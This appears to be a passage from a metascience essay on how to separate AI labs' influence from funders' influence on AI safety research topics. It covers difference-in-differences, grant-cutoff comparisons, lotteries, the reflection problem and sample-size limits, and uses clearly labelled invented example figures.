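The numbers are likely to be small, however. The fund's public records mostly cover the months before the cut-off, and other donors may have funded the researchers who lost money. July recipients may also have saved their grants in case they had to repay them. The comparison is still worth making, since applicants in the summer of 2022 could not have known that the date would matter.

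### The end of OpenAI's Superalignment team

Among the labs, the usual candidate is OpenAI's Superalignment team. OpenAI announced the team in July 2023 and promised it 20 per cent of the company's computing power over four years. It worked on scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. In May 2024 its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left, and OpenAI disbanded it. According to the genealogy, the topic thereby lost its main institutional backer. If the team had been drawing outside researchers to scalable oversight, the topic should have made up a smaller share of research elsewhere in the following year or two.

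This event is not independent of the research agenda. When he left, Leike said publicly that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leadership about its priorities. That disagreement may have changed what the team worked on, and what outsiders expected of it, well before May. Leike also joined Anthropic within weeks, so scalable oversight lost a backer at OpenAI and gained one at Anthropic. An analyst who found no decline in work on scalable oversight could not tell whether OpenAI had never had any influence on it or Anthropic had replaced that influence.

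The team also existed for ten months, less than the year or more that a typical grant takes to produce a paper, and any work it had nearly finished when it ended in May 2024 would have come out later. In December 2024, OpenAI published its work on deliberative alignment, a method that trains models to reason about written safety rules. In the genealogy, this counts as a continuation of the team's goals elsewhere. A keyword search for "scalable oversight" would miss it, so relabelling could produce the decline that the analyst is looking for.

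Tracking what former team members work on later would only show how OpenAI affected its own staff. To measure the effect on outside researchers, an analyst could follow university groups that had built directly on the team's papers and compare them with groups that worked on oversight independently. A difference-in-differences design comparing researchers tied to a lab with researchers tied to a funder would need a cleaner break than this one.

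### Matching a call for proposals to later papers

Open Philanthropy chose both the date and the contents of its 2025 call, so the call is not a natural experiment, but it has the advantage of a detailed text. The funder expected to spend about $40 million over five months on 21 research areas. A separate guide, Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* (2025), describes each area and marks eight with a star as favourites and three with a dagger for their high bar for funding. The funder encourages applicants considering several areas to avoid those with a dagger and ideally choose one with a star.

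The comparison with later papers could go as follows:

1. Fix the text and its date. Applications closed on 15 April 2025, but according to Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025), a later version of the page, the form stayed open until 15 July, mainly for people whom the funder had asked to revise and resubmit.
2. Separate what the guide asks for from what it cites. Its summaries of earlier work will match older papers by design, so only the criteria and example projects should count as requests.
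3. Score every safety paper from several years before and after the call for its similarity to each area, with embeddings or a language model. Human readers who do not know the papers' dates should check a sample.
4. Compare the growth of the starred areas with that of the others, allowing for how fast each was already growing.

The last step matters most, as these invented shares of safety papers show.

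| | 2022 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starred areas | 10% | 16% | 24% |
| Unmarked areas | 14% | 16% | 18% |

After the call, the starred areas gain 8 points and the unmarked areas gain 2, a difference of 6 points. The starred areas had already gained 4 points more than the others over the previous two years. If that trend continued, only 2 points are left to attribute to the call, and even those could be there because the funder guessed correctly which areas would grow. The comparison could also understate the call's effect if the funder starred areas at the height of their popularity, because those areas might have declined without the call.

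The list probably followed the field. Open Philanthropy drew it up "in consultation with our technical advisors" and says the list leans towards areas its evaluators know. Peter Favaloro, who posted the guide on the Alignment Forum, called it an "opinionated overview of recent work" and said it linked to hundreds of papers and posts. The funder still seems to work this way, since MATS tells prospective fellows that writing a section of a future call usually involves a long literature review and asking many outsiders for their opinions.

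Several of the starred areas start from lab papers. The section on backdoors, hidden triggers that make a model misbehave, builds on experiments that Anthropic published in January 2024. Adversarial training means training a model on inputs designed to make it fail, and the section on alternatives to it cites deliberative alignment, which OpenAI had published shortly before the call. A 2026 paper that extends deliberative alignment would closely match the funder's text, but its authors may have taken the idea directly from OpenAI. If they instead found it in the guide, the funder passed on OpenAI's idea, and both could be credited with influencing the paper.

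Work that matches a funder's unusual request is better evidence of the funder's influence than work in a broad area it supports. Some of the guide's roughly one hundred example projects are very specific. One is to train a model to resist disturbances to its internal activity, using an ellipsoid fitted to real data instead of the usual ball-shaped limit on those disturbances. If three groups with no earlier work on the subject did this in 2026, the guide would be a likely cause, unless one of them had suggested the project to the funder.

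Requests that go against a trend are also informative, because a funder that follows the field would not make them. In 2025, Open Philanthropy asked for methods that went beyond sparse autoencoders, which it called the most widely studied way to find features inside models. If the share of papers on sparse autoencoders later fell, the fall would be hard to explain as a continuation of an earlier rise. But Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced the same year that it was giving sparse autoencoders lower priority, which could also have caused a fall. To separate the two influences, an analyst would have to look for papers that cite either the request or the announcement but not both, or for grantees who changed course before the announcement.

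The 2021 call shows the same problem over a longer period. In it, Olah asked whether researchers could "unfold" networks whose neurons each respond to several unrelated things. Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to do that, and Anthropic published prominent work on them in May 2024. The papers closely match the call and came after it, as they would if the funder had influenced the lab. But Olah leads Anthropic's interpretability team, so the call and the papers partly reflect one person's plans.

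Most of the evidence for the 2025 call does not exist yet. Someone who applied early and finished a project in six months could have had a paper at a conference in the summer of 2026. A two-year project approved in June 2025 will end in June 2027, and its papers may not reach a conference until 2028. An analyst who ran the comparison in late 2026 would mainly be measuring grantees who had short projects or had begun the work before they applied, and these are the grantees the funder is least likely to have steered.

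## Designs that could separate lab influence from funder influence

Researchers whose papers match the 2025 call may have chosen their topics because of the funder, because of the labs whose work the call cites, or for other reasons. To choose a design that can separate these explanations, an analyst should first write down what each one predicts. The last column of the table marks where the predictions are the same.

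| | Lab steering | Funder steering | Selection | Common shock | Explanations that can look the same |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topics | People with lab ties move to the labs' topics | Grantees move to the funder's topics | People with ties were already on the topic | Everyone moves, with or without ties | All four, in totals for the whole field |
| Citations | More citations to lab papers | More citations to grantees' papers and to papers that the call recommends | No change when a tie begins | More citations to papers about the event | All except selection, if the call and the event both draw attention to lab papers |
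| Co-authorship | Papers with lab staff, then a change of topic | Papers with other grantees or with mentors | Papers with people already on the same topic | No particular pattern | Lab and funder steering, if the mentors work at labs |
| Acknowledgements | Thanks for computing time or model access, or no thanks at all | Thanks for a grant | Thanks for a grant or for access | No change in the share of papers that thank anyone | Steering and selection by the same actor |
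| Timing | Topic changes after the lab tie begins | Topic changes after the call or the award | Topic changes before the tie | Topics change together, but papers appear at different times | All four, if the delays are unknown |

Dates can separate steering from selection only if the analyst follows individual researchers. The topic row helps most where labs and funders favour different topics. If both favour interpretability, a researcher with a grant and a lab mentor will move towards it whoever persuaded her, so an analyst should start with topics that only labs or only funders favour.

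### Four groups of researchers

The basic design compares researchers with ties only to labs, only to funders, to both, and to neither. A lab tie could be a job, an internship, a joint paper or early access to a model. A funder tie could be a grant or a fellowship. Each tie needs a start date, so that a researcher can change groups when a new tie begins.

A panel regression follows the same people over several years:

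y_ikt = α_ik + δ_kt + β_L L_ikt + β_F F_ikt + β_LF L_ikt F_ikt + ε_ikt

Here y_ikt is the share of researcher i's papers in year t that are about topic k. L_ikt equals 1 once the researcher has a tie to a lab that favours the topic, and 0 before that. F_ikt is defined the same way for funders. Since papers take time to appear, the analyst would switch each variable to 1 a year or two after the tie begins.

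The researcher effect α_ik is the person's usual share of work on topic k, and including it removes the person's permanent preferences. It has to differ by topic because a researcher's shares add up to 100 per cent every year, so a single effect for each person would be the same for everyone. The topic-year effect δ_kt removes any change that reaches all researchers equally, including the simplest common shocks, but it also removes some real influence. If a lab releases a free tool and everyone takes up interpretability as a result, the whole effect goes into δ_kt and β_L is zero.

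The invented figures below show how the coefficients work for one topic, with groups of equal size.

| Ties gained between the two periods | Share before | Share after | Change | Change beyond the group with no ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10% | 14% | 4 | – |
| Lab only | 20% | 30% | 10 | 6 |
| Funder only | 16% | 23% | 7 | 3 |
| Both | 25% | 42% | 17 | 13 |

The lab coefficient β_L is 6 points and the funder coefficient β_F is 3. If the two effects added up, people with both ties would gain 9 points. They gain 13, so the interaction term β_LF is 4. Perhaps a grant gives people time to use the lab's models, or perhaps people who were already turning to the topic sought out both the lab and the funder. In either case, an analyst cannot attribute the 4 points to just one of them.

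An analyst who drops the interaction and assigns each person to only one category can find a larger effect for either labs or funders, depending on where people with both ties are placed. Counting them as lab researchers gives a lab effect of 9.5 points and a funder effect of 3, while counting them as grantees gives a lab effect of 6 and a funder effect of 8.

Unacknowledged grants also distort the comparison. If a third of the apparent lab-only group had grants they never mentioned, that group's change would be about 12 points, and the estimated lab effect would rise from 6 to about 8.

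### When the comparison group moves too

The figures above come from difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in a comparison group from the change in the group of interest. This works only if the comparison group shows how the group of interest would otherwise have changed. In another invented example, a lab gives some outside researchers early access to an interpretability tool, and the analyst compares them with similar researchers without access. The table gives interpretability's share of each group's papers in three situations.

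| What happened | Early-access group | Comparison group | Estimate | True effect of the tool on the early-access group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the early-access group uses the tool | 10% → 26% | 10% → 14% | 16 − 4 = 12 | 12 |
| The lab soon publishes the tool, and the comparison group uses it as well | 10% → 26% | 10% → 22% | 16 − 12 = 4 | 12 |
| The tool changes nothing, but a new model interests the early-access group more | 10% → 26% | 10% → 14% | 16 − 4 = 12 | 0 |

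When the lab publishes the tool, the estimate falls to a third of the true effect because the lab now influences the comparison group too. The remaining 4 points are the effect of getting the tool early. When a new model causes the change, the data are identical to those in the first row, even though the tool had no effect. Looking at how the same two groups reacted to earlier models would help expose this error. Checking that both groups were on the same trend beforehand would miss it, because the new model affected them differently only when it appeared.

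Using grantees as the comparison group for people with lab ties can underestimate the lab's influence if the lab also influences the funder. For example, if the funder notices the tool and issues a call for work that uses it, the grantees also move towards the lab's topic, and the estimate shrinks.

### Funded and narrowly rejected applicants

Economists of science have found better comparison groups in grant application records. Applicants to the same programme have similar interests and hopes, and those who just miss an award resemble those who just get one. *The Effects of Research & Development Funding on Scientific Productivity* describes a study of this kind by Jacob and Lefgren, who had records of all training and standard research grant applications to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) from 1980 to 2000. They used a regression discontinuity design, checking for a jump in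 outcomes at the score where funding stops.

In a hypothetical AI safety version, a funder ranks 100 proposals about interpretability and funds the top 30. The analyst compares the applicants ranked 26 to 30 with those ranked 31 to 35. Three years later, interpretability makes up 60 per cent of the first group's papers and 45 per cent of the second's. If the two groups were alike beforehand, the grants added 15 percentage points. If the share were instead 60 per cent in both groups, the funder would have selected people who were going to do the work anyway.

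The comparison has to be between applicants close to the funding cutoff. In *A Meta-evaluation of Scientific Research Proposals*, Bornmann, Leydesdorff and Van den Besselaar (2009) examined 671 applications in the social sciences and 668 in the life sciences. In both fields, successful applicants did better on average than all the rejected ones, but the most eminent rejected applicants had a higher citation impact than the successful ones. The second comparison is uneven because it compares only the best rejected applicants with all the successful ones, but it shows that the choice of which rejected applicants to include can reverse the result.

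Rejected applications are also almost never visible to outsiders. *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (2026) points out that reviewers' scores exist for every application, while most studies have outcomes only for the funded ones. It describes one exception, in which a temporary increase in American science spending allowed the NIH's heart, lung and blood institute to fund 165 grants that would normally have missed its funding cutoff, alongside 458 that met it. The extra grants had a similar citation impact per million dollars to those that met the cutoff. However, they were not a random sample of the proposals below it, so they cannot represent the rejected ones.

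Kyle Myers, an economist at Harvard Business School, applied this idea to the direction of research. In *Scientist led or mission oriented* (2019), he describes a study of NIH calls for proposals on narrow subjects, such as brain tumours in children. Each call set aside roughly $2 million to $3 million. He compared applicants whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of funding differed because of unrelated budget limits. Such cases arise because reviewers are grouped by branch of science while the money is divided by disease, as the appendix to his *The Elasticity of Science* explains. Two proposals can get the same score from the same reviewers and then compete for different budgets, one of which runs out sooner.

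Grant winners published more than unsuccessful applicants, and their papers were closer to what the call for proposals had asked for. Both differences faded after four to five years, so the grants steered researchers only temporarily. A study of AI safety that measured topics two years after an award could find strong steering that would be gone by the sixth year. A study could also miss the effect by averaging over whole careers.

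Repeating this for AI safety would require a funder to share the names, scores and proposals of rejected applicants with an outside analyst. The funder would also need to have ranked the proposals. In the 2025 call, the funder asked some applicants to revise and resubmit, which makes it harder to separate winners from losers. Myers dealt with resubmissions by using only each applicant's first attempt.

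A second limitation is that everyone in the comparison has already written a proposal, so the design measures the effect of getting the money but misses changes researchers made in the hope of getting it. For example, if a robustness researcher switches to interpretability to please the funder and then narrowly misses the award, she counts as part of the comparison group even though the funder influenced her choice of topic.

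Grants can also influence people who never applied. Myers's lecture slides, *The Economics of Science* (2023), summarise a study he wrote with Lanahan on US Department of Energy grants to small firms. Some states topped up these grants by 25 to 100 per cent, so certain technologies received extra money for reasons unrelated to their promise. Each extra $1 million led to about 2.9 patents worldwide, of which the firms with the grants produced only 26 per cent. Patents that acknowledged the department accounted for an even smaller share. If AI safety grants spread ideas in the same way, a comparison of applicants would miss most of a funder's influence on the field.

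Awarding grants by lottery would provide the cleanest comparison. Myers (2023) argues in *Experimentation at NIH* that NIH should run experiments on its own funding, which it has rarely done. Partial lotteries, which leave some awards to chance, already exist, and the think tank IFP notes that the British government's Metascience Unit has produced evidence on them.

The best experiment for separating lab influence from funder influence would involve one lab and one funder. Suppose 200 borderline applicants want both a philanthropic grant and early access to a lab's models. A lottery gives 50 of them only the grant, 50 only the access, 50 both and 50 neither. These are the same four groups as in the panel regression, but researchers' interests and sponsors' preferences no longer determine who has which tie. The differences between the groups' later topics would estimate β_L, β_F and the interaction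 without any assumption about trends. The estimates would apply only to borderline applicants and these two kinds of support.

### What it costs to change a scientist's topic

*The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) estimates how much money it takes to attract scientists to a funding call outside their usual subject, and it includes scientists who did not apply. If researchers far from the subject apply to a generous call about as often as closer researchers apply to a smaller one, the extra money has offset the distance.

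To measure distance, Myers used an algorithm that the US National Library of Medicine developed to find related articles. For two documents a and b,

Sim(a, b) = Σ_j w_ja × w_jb, where w_jx = λ_jx × √(1/f_j)

The value of λ_jx increases with how often topic j occurs in document x, and f_j is the topic's frequency in the whole literature. Two documents are therefore similar if both often mention the same rare topics. Myers compared each call's text with each scientist's earlier papers, then modelled the decision to apply as a trade-off between expected reward and cost. The reward depends on the money available and the likely number of competitors, and the cost depends on how far the scientist would have to move from their earlier research.

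He found that it takes a fourfold increase in expected funding to get a scientist to choose a next project that is one standard deviation less similar to their past work. That is a small change. In the appendix's example, a scientist has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys. A dengue vaccine trial in monkeys would be an unusually similar next project, and a vaccine against the monkey equivalent of HIV would be an average one. Expected funding would have to be four times as high for the scientist to choose the second project over the first.

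The abstract of an earlier draft, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), gives the cost as an extra $1 million a year. A fourfold increase of that size would be a rise from about $330,000 to $1.3 million. In his 2019 account, Myers estimated that a scientist would expect roughly $4 million to change direction by 30 per cent, more than any common type of NIH grant provides.

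These figures suggest that much of the apparent response to a call is selection, since most scientists who apply are already close to the subject. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being in the top percentile of similarity to the subject had roughly 100 times as much effect on the chance of applying as being at the 80th percentile.

The numbers may not carry over to AI safety, for two reasons. First, biomedical researchers often depend on pieces of equipment that each cost more than $100,000, while a robustness researcher may need little more than new code and computing time to study interpretability. Changing direction should therefore be easier in AI safety, although researchers still lose the value of their specialised skills. Second, NIH staff told Myers that they used targeted calls to fill gaps where few scientists were working,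 so the subjects were probably unpopular. Open Philanthropy's 2025 list probably reflected what the field was already working on, so a strong response to it would be less surprising, and less of that response would be due to the funder's influence.

Myers's design could put lab and funder influence on one scale. An analyst who added lab programmes to the model could estimate how large a grant it takes to attract the same researchers as, say, six months of early access to an AI model. If that access were worth $500,000 to a researcher, the lab would have more power to redirect her work than a funder offering $100,000 (both amounts are invented).

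The design needs four kinds of data: who applied to each programme, who could have applied but did not, what each person had published before, and how much money was available for each subject. A corpus of safety papers could supply the non-applicants and the earlier publications, but the applicants' names are private. The amounts per subject are also missing for the 2025 call, which announced only a total. The stars marking the funder's favourite areas might partly make up for the missing amounts.

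### When a leading researcher leaves

The designs so far measure the effect of gaining a grant or a tie. Another option is to measure the effect of losing someone influential. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) studied how areas of biomedical research changed after a leading scientist died. From 12,935 elite life scientists, they selected the 452 who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research.

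They began with the articles the scientist published as last author in the five years before death. The last author is usually the head of the laboratory. For each article, they used the same related-articles algorithm as Myers to find a small subfield of similar papers. This method does not rely on citations or co-authorship, so they could study those separately. They found 3,076 subfields that had lost a star and matched them with 31,142 subfields whose stars were still alive. The matched articles came from the same journal and year, had similar citation counts and numbers of authors, and were by scientists of similar age. They removed any comparison article that was related to the dead scientist's own article, so that the death would not affect the comparison subfields.

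Their model for the number of articles in subfield i in year t is

E[y_it] = exp(β₀ + β₁ After_it + β₂ After_it × Treated_i + f(age_it) + δ_t + γ_i)

After_it becomes 1 in the year after the death, and Treated_i is 1 for subfields that lost their star. Comparison subfields get the death date of the star they are matched with. The other terms control for the subfield's age, the calendar year and permanent differences between subfields. The effect of the death, in per cent, is 100 × (exp(β₂) − 1).

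After a death, articles by the star's former co-authors fell by 20.7 per cent relative to the comparison subfields. Articles by everyone else rose by 8.6 per cent, and the effects grew over time. All counts exclude the star's own articles. Co-authors had produced only about a ninth of the articles, so the total rose by about 5 per cent, but that increase could be due to chance. The subfields had been on similar trends before the deaths.

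The number of newcomers' articles in the top 1 per cent by citations rose by about 38 per cent. The overall growth in newcomers' articles came from those that cited nothing else in the subfield, which increased by about 14 per cent, while the number that did cite it hardly changed. Azoulay and colleagues found little sign that stars had used control of grants or journals to keep people out. More outsiders came in when the star had been especially accomplished, so they concluded that outsiders had mostly been reluctant to challenge a leader.

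Most of the designs above measure influence by whether other people join the actor's topic, but in these subfields, part of a star's influence was that other people stayed away. If Anthropic's interpretability team has a similar effect, a university group may avoid a problem because it expects the team to solve it first. That influence on the agenda would leave no citation, grant or joint paper.

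Deaths among leading AI safety researchers are too rare for such a study, but departures from labs could be used instead. An analyst would find the subfields around a departing researcher's recent work, match them with subfields led by people who stayed, and count papers by former colleagues and by outsiders. Unlike a death, a resignation could help separate the researcher's influence from the lab's, because she can keep publishing elsewhere. If outsiders keep following her topics after she moves, her ideas probably attracted them. If they stop while she is still publishing, the lab's models, money or reputation probably mattered more. The same comparison could cover grant officers who leave a philanthropic funder.

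The main weakness of using departures is that the agenda may have begun to change before the person left, as it may have with OpenAI's Superalignment team. Azoulay and colleagues faced a milder version of this problem, since 51 per cent of the scientists they studied died after a long illness and could have prepared a successor. They checked the 41 per cent of deaths that were sudden and found the same pattern. In AI safety, the closest equivalent to a sudden death would be a departure for family reasons, poor health or visa trouble.

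The analyst would need dated job histories, some evidence of why each person left, and a reliable way to find subfields. AI has no equivalent of the professional indexers who tag every biomedical article from a fixed list of terms, so the subfields would depend on authors' own wording and could shift when authors relabel their work. Papers from labs may also list dozens of authors in an order that doesn't show who led the work.

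### The reflection problem

Labs and funders also watch each other, which creates a problem that a larger dataset would not solve. The economist Charles Manski described the basic form of this problem in *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects* (1991) and named it the reflection problem. It arises when someone tries to infer from behaviour alone whether a group's average behaviour influences its members. The average is calculated from those same members' behaviour, so it moves when they do, as a mirror image moves with the person in front of it.

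In a simple version of his model, let y_i be the share of researcher i's papers about interpretability, m the average share in her group, and z_i her own interest in the subject:

y_i = β m + z_i

The coefficient β is the influence of the group. Averaging both sides over the group, with z̄ as the members' average interest, gives m = β m + z̄, and therefore

m = z̄ / (1 − β)

Suppose the group's average share is 20 per cent. Its members may have an average interest of 20 per cent and ignore one another (β = 0), or they may have an average interest of 10 per cent, which the group's influence doubles (β = 0.5). If the analyst cannot measure interest on the same scale as publications, the average alone cannot distinguish the two cases.

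Measuring the traits that affect people's choices helps only if those traits are moderately related to group membership. Manski proved that β remains unknown in his linear model if the traits follow completely from group membership or are unrelated to it on average. The first case would arise if everyone with lab ties had the same interest, and the analyst could not then separate the effect of the group from the effect of the trait. In the second case, every group has the same average, so there is nothing to compare. The analyst also has to know in advance whom each researcher looks to. Manski concludes in the version published in 1993 that inference is otherwise impossible.

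Labs and funders can influence each other. Suppose that over two years the labs raise interpretability's share of their work by 10 percentage points, and a funder raises its share of their grants by 5. All four hypothetical histories in the table produce exactly these changes.

| History | Labs' own change | Copied from the funder | Funder's own change | Copied from the labs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
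| The funder follows the labs | 10 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| The labs follow the funder | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Each follows the other | 5 | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| A new model prompts both | 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 |

To separate lab influence from funder influence, an analyst needs an event that affected one and could not have directly affected the other. If a donor's wealth unexpectedly doubled and the funder they support spent more on interpretability, a later shift toward interpretability at the labs would suggest that they follow the funder. But a donor whose wealth is in technology shares would be a poor choice, because the AI boom that raises the value of those shares also raises the labs' budgets.

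Cohen-Cole (2004) argues that the reflection problem is specific to models in which people respond only to their own group, and that adding influence between groups can resolve it. AI safety researchers plausibly respond to several groups, including labs, funders and colleagues at universities. But this solution requires the groups to be distinct, and labs and funders have shared advisers and former staff. If one person advises a funder and leads a team at a lab, an event that changes that person's mind will affect both the funder and the lab.

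### How many papers the tests need

Even a good design can fail for lack of data. The AI Safety Research Tracker contains 120 papers that credit Open Philanthropy. Spread over 17 topics and eight years, they average 0.88 per topic-year, so chance alone would leave about 41 per cent of the 136 topic-years empty. A rise from one paper to two would look like a doubling of the funder's interest.

Combining topic-years helps, but not enough. Suppose the analyst studies only interpretability and splits the 120 papers into 60 early and 60 late ones. A common rule for the smallest change that a test will detect four times out of five, at the usual 5 per cent significance level, is

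Δ = 2.8 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares in the two periods and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of papers. If interpretability starts at 28 per cent, its share of all the safety papers in the Tracker, it would have to reach about 52 per cent. To detect a change of 5 points, the analyst would need about 1,300 papers in each period, and the Tracker has only 2,328 safety papers from all sources.

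Comparing the funder's change with the labs' makes an effect harder to detect, because the comparison combines the uncertainty in both changes. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic have at most 232 papers in the same data, counting every affiliation. If half of these fall in each period, the funder's change would have to differ from the labs' by about 28 points to be detectable.

These calculations also treat every paper as independent, although one team may write several on the same subject. If the 120 papers came from 30 teams with four papers each, and the correlation between papers from the same team were 0.5, they would carry as much information as 48 independent papers. The smallest detectable change would then rise from 24 points to about 37. Azoulay and colleagues allowed for the same problem by grouping all of each star's subfields when they calculated their margins of error.

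Applicant studies run into similar limits. *Science Utopia?* (2026) simulated research communities of 500 AI agents and compared applicants that narrowly won funding with those that narrowly lost. With 444 applications in 183 competitions, the estimated effect on later funding was −1.5 units, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −14.5 to 11.5. This illustrates how imprecise such estimates can be, though a simulation is not evidence about how human researchers behave. Open Philanthropy's 2021 call had 23 recipients, and only some of them can have been close to the funding cutoff.

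An analyst could get more information from a small field by adding preprints and forum posts. The analyst could also measure how far each researcher's work moves towards the text of a funding call, instead of counting papers in 17 categories, because a continuous score captures small shifts that category counts miss. Neither change would remove the dependence between papers from the same team.

### Which methods can separate the two

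The table ranks the methods by how well they could distinguish a lab's influence from a funder's, starting with the most promising.

| Method | Can it separate labs from funders? | What it needs, or why it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Tracing papers to one actor's unusual request | Now, for a few papers | The request must be specific, and the authors must have had no earlier work on it |
| Comparing grantees on either side of the FTX repayment date | Now, but only for the funder's effect | Few grantees, and incomplete public records |
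| Lottery for grants and lab access | With obtainable data | A funder and a lab willing to leave borderline cases to chance |
| Funded against narrowly rejected applicants, for both labs and funders | With obtainable data | Scores and names of rejected applicants |
| Survey of authors about where their topics came from | With obtainable data | Honest answers and accurate memories |
| Panel regression on the four groups | With obtainable data, in part | CVs and grant lists with dates; changes in taste remain a problem |
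| Myers's model of decisions to apply | With obtainable data, in part | Applicants' names, and the money on offer for each subject |
| Departures of leading researchers | Probably not for many years | Too few departures, and most are not accidental |
| Yearly series of grants and papers | No | Unknown delays, few years and mutual influence |
| Citation ratios and shared phrases | No | Grantees cite labs for many reasons |
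| Co-authorship networks | No | Shared interests cause both links and topics |
| Counts of acknowledgements | No | The same names appear under steering and selection |
| Topic shares of labs and universities | No | Funders do not appear in the data |

The methods marked "No" fail as tests on their own, but they can still be useful. Topic shares provide the outcome measure for nearly every design above, and acknowledgements help sort researchers into the four groups.

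A survey is the easiest of the options that need new data, because it does not require a lab or funder to open its files. Manski lists three sources of evidence on social influence: experiments, observed behaviour, and people's own statements about why they acted. Authors may not remember where an idea came from, and some will not want to admit that funding influenced their choice of topic. An analyst could check their answers against dated drafts, grant proposals and earlier papers. Asking the same people each year, before they know which grants or jobs they will get, would reduce the reliance on memory and record interests that are unobserved in the panel regression.
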